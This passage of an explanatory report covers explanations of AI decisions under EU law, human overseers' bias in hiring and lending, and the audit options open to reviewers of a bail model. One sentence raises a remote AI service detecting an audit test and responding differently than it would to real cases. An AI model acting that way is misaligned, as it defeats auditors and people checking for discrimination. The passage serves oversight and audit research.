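Supporters of a right to explanation see an explanation as the first step in challenging a decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, says explanations must enable people to contest decisions effectively. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium), says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

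This defence is strongest for mistakes of fact. Suppose a bank refuses a woman credit because of a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name. She only needs to learn that the missed payment counted against her, and she could learn that from a rough explanation. The bank also has less reason to hide this than to hide discrimination, because it gains nothing from turning away a good customer by mistake.

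An explanation can also become evidence against the organisation that gives it. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" became a central issue in court because the company had given it to CK to explain her score. Without any duty to explain, CK would have had only the refusal.

The Digital Omnibus strengthens this threat for some companies. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises certain AI systems, can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and can appoint independent experts. Companies that answer its requests with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" face fines. The word "incomplete" matters because an explanation like E3 misleads mainly by omission.

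However, these powers cover only systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines, again with exceptions. National authorities would normally oversee a purpose-built bail or credit model. The fine for misleading information applies to answers given to the AI Office, so a customer who receives a misleading explanation would need to rely on another rule.

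Consumer organisations may be better placed than individual customers to detect misleading explanations. A&O Shearman notes that they have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026. An organisation with hundreds of refused applicants could compare their explanations and look for the contradictions that Le Merrer and Trédan described, although it would also need records of people who were accepted. The right to sue is too new for anyone to know whether this will work.

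The threat of liability deters a company only if someone is likely to discover the falsehood and pursue it. CK did both in a dispute over a phone contract, but more than five years passed between her victory in Austria in October 2019 and the judgment in Luxembourg in February 2025, and few people would persist that long.

### Overseers in hiring and lending

The AI Act relies heavily on the employees who supervise AI systems. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, is the largest experiment on such people. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some worked with a generic AI that discriminated, and others with an AI designed to be fair.

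The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less gender-biased, though the professionals' own prejudices still affected those decisions.

The researchers then interviewed some participants and held workshops with them and with policymakers and experts on fair AI. Participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the interviews pointed to a need for guidance on when to override the AI. An overseer who notices discrimination may still think correcting it is not part of the job.

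The experiment compared two kinds of recommendation, not two kinds of explanation, so it can't show whether a faithful explanation of the discriminatory AI would have changed the result. The professionals' hiring decisions were also simulated. But they do this work for a living, which makes them a closer match for the overseers in Article 14 than the students and online workers in most studies of explanations.

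### What else a reviewer could have

The table lists what a reviewer of the bail model could have had besides a summary written to win approval, what each item would have revealed, and how well people have used it.

| What the reviewer gets | What it would reveal about the bail model | Evidence that people use it well |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rates by group | Any racial gap in "risky" labels, but not its cause | Weak |
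| The ability to pose test cases | That changing race can change a label | Mixed |
| Access to the model and data | The rules that use race and gender | Good for short rule lists, poor for charts |
| An explanation chosen independently | Probably the use of race and gender | One small group of students |
| Training | Nothing directly | Weak |

Outcome rates are the simplest of these to calculate. A court could compare the shares of Black and white defendants that the model labels risky, and the result would not depend on how the model is explained. The comparison would not show what caused a gap, but someone concerned about unequal treatment might act on the gap alone.

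In the loan and parole experiments, telling people about a model's unequal outcomes had at most a limited effect on their decisions. But participants in both experiments judged one applicant or prisoner at a time, and a group statistic gives little guidance about an individual. An administrator deciding whether to buy a model could use that statistic more directly, by refusing any model whose gap in outcomes between groups exceeds a limit.

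Comparing outcome rates between groups also requires records of people's race or gender, which many organisations avoid collecting. The Digital Omnibus now lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, provided no other data would do and strict safeguards are in place. One safeguard bars other parties from accessing the data, so an outside reviewer would probably have to trust the company's own figures.

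A reviewer who can pose test cases can change the race on a defendant's record and keep everything else the same. For the made-up 25-year-old with no convictions, this would change the label and prove that E3 had left something out. But if both sets of rules clear a defendant, changing the race would not change the label, and a reviewer who tried only that record might wrongly conclude that race made no difference.

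Liu and colleagues found that letting people change the facts in a record did not improve their decisions. The six law students who could question the bail model already knew to ask about race. An obvious remedy is to change the race on all 8,000 or so test records and report how many labels change, so that less depends on the reader's hunches. Software can also compare an explanation with the model and flag what the explanation omits. Both checks are of little use if a remote service detects the test and responds differently than it would to a real case. Changing the recorded gender would also reveal nothing about a model that relies on a proxy, such as attendance at a women's college.

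Access to the model itself avoids some of these problems. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish between auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs, auditors who can inspect a model's internal workings, and auditors who also have its training data, code and documentation. They argue that access to inputs and outputs alone is too limited for a rigorous audit, partly because explanations built from them are often unreliable. Companies worry about leaks, but the paper describes technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors inspect a model without taking it away. The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet takes a similar approach by sending disputed trade secrets to a court.

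Access to the bail model would have been decisive because its rules named race openly, and almost all the law students who read them rejected the model. But few commercial models consist of a page of rules, and the data scientists who studied charts of income models missed most of the flaws in the data. Auditors also need time, tools and specific questions, and the case for giving them access rests more on what it would allow them to do than on experimental evidence of what they do with it.

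Another option is to keep the explanations as they are but have someone other than the seller choose between them. If a court had hired an independent analyst to pick whichever of the three bail explanations had the highest fidelity, the analyst would have picked E2, which mentioned race and gender. On about 8,000 test records, E2 disagreed with the model roughly 88 times and E3 roughly 144 times. That difference is nearly four times its standard error, so a new sample of defendants would probably have given the same order. Almost all the students who read E2 rejected the model.

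This evidence comes from about ten people, none of whom knew why they had received E2. The rule of picking the highest-fidelity explanation would also fail when a proxy matches a prohibited feature exactly. To prevent the cherry-picking that Hinns and colleagues described, the analyst would have to announce the rule before seeing the candidates. An analyst paid by the seller might also have much the same incentives as the seller.

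The law provides for training more readily than for any other safeguard, but the Digital Omnibus has weakened the training requirement. The AI Act had required organisations to ensure that staff understood AI well enough for their work. Organisations must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

A trained reader of E3 would know that high fidelity does not rule out the use of race, but would not know whether this model used it. Most of the law students who read E1 or E3 approved the model despite the warning about correlation. In other experiments, neither experience with machine learning nor medical training reliably protected readers from being misled. It might be more useful to teach court administrators to withhold approval until someone with access to the model has reported how many labels change when the defendant's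 race is changed.
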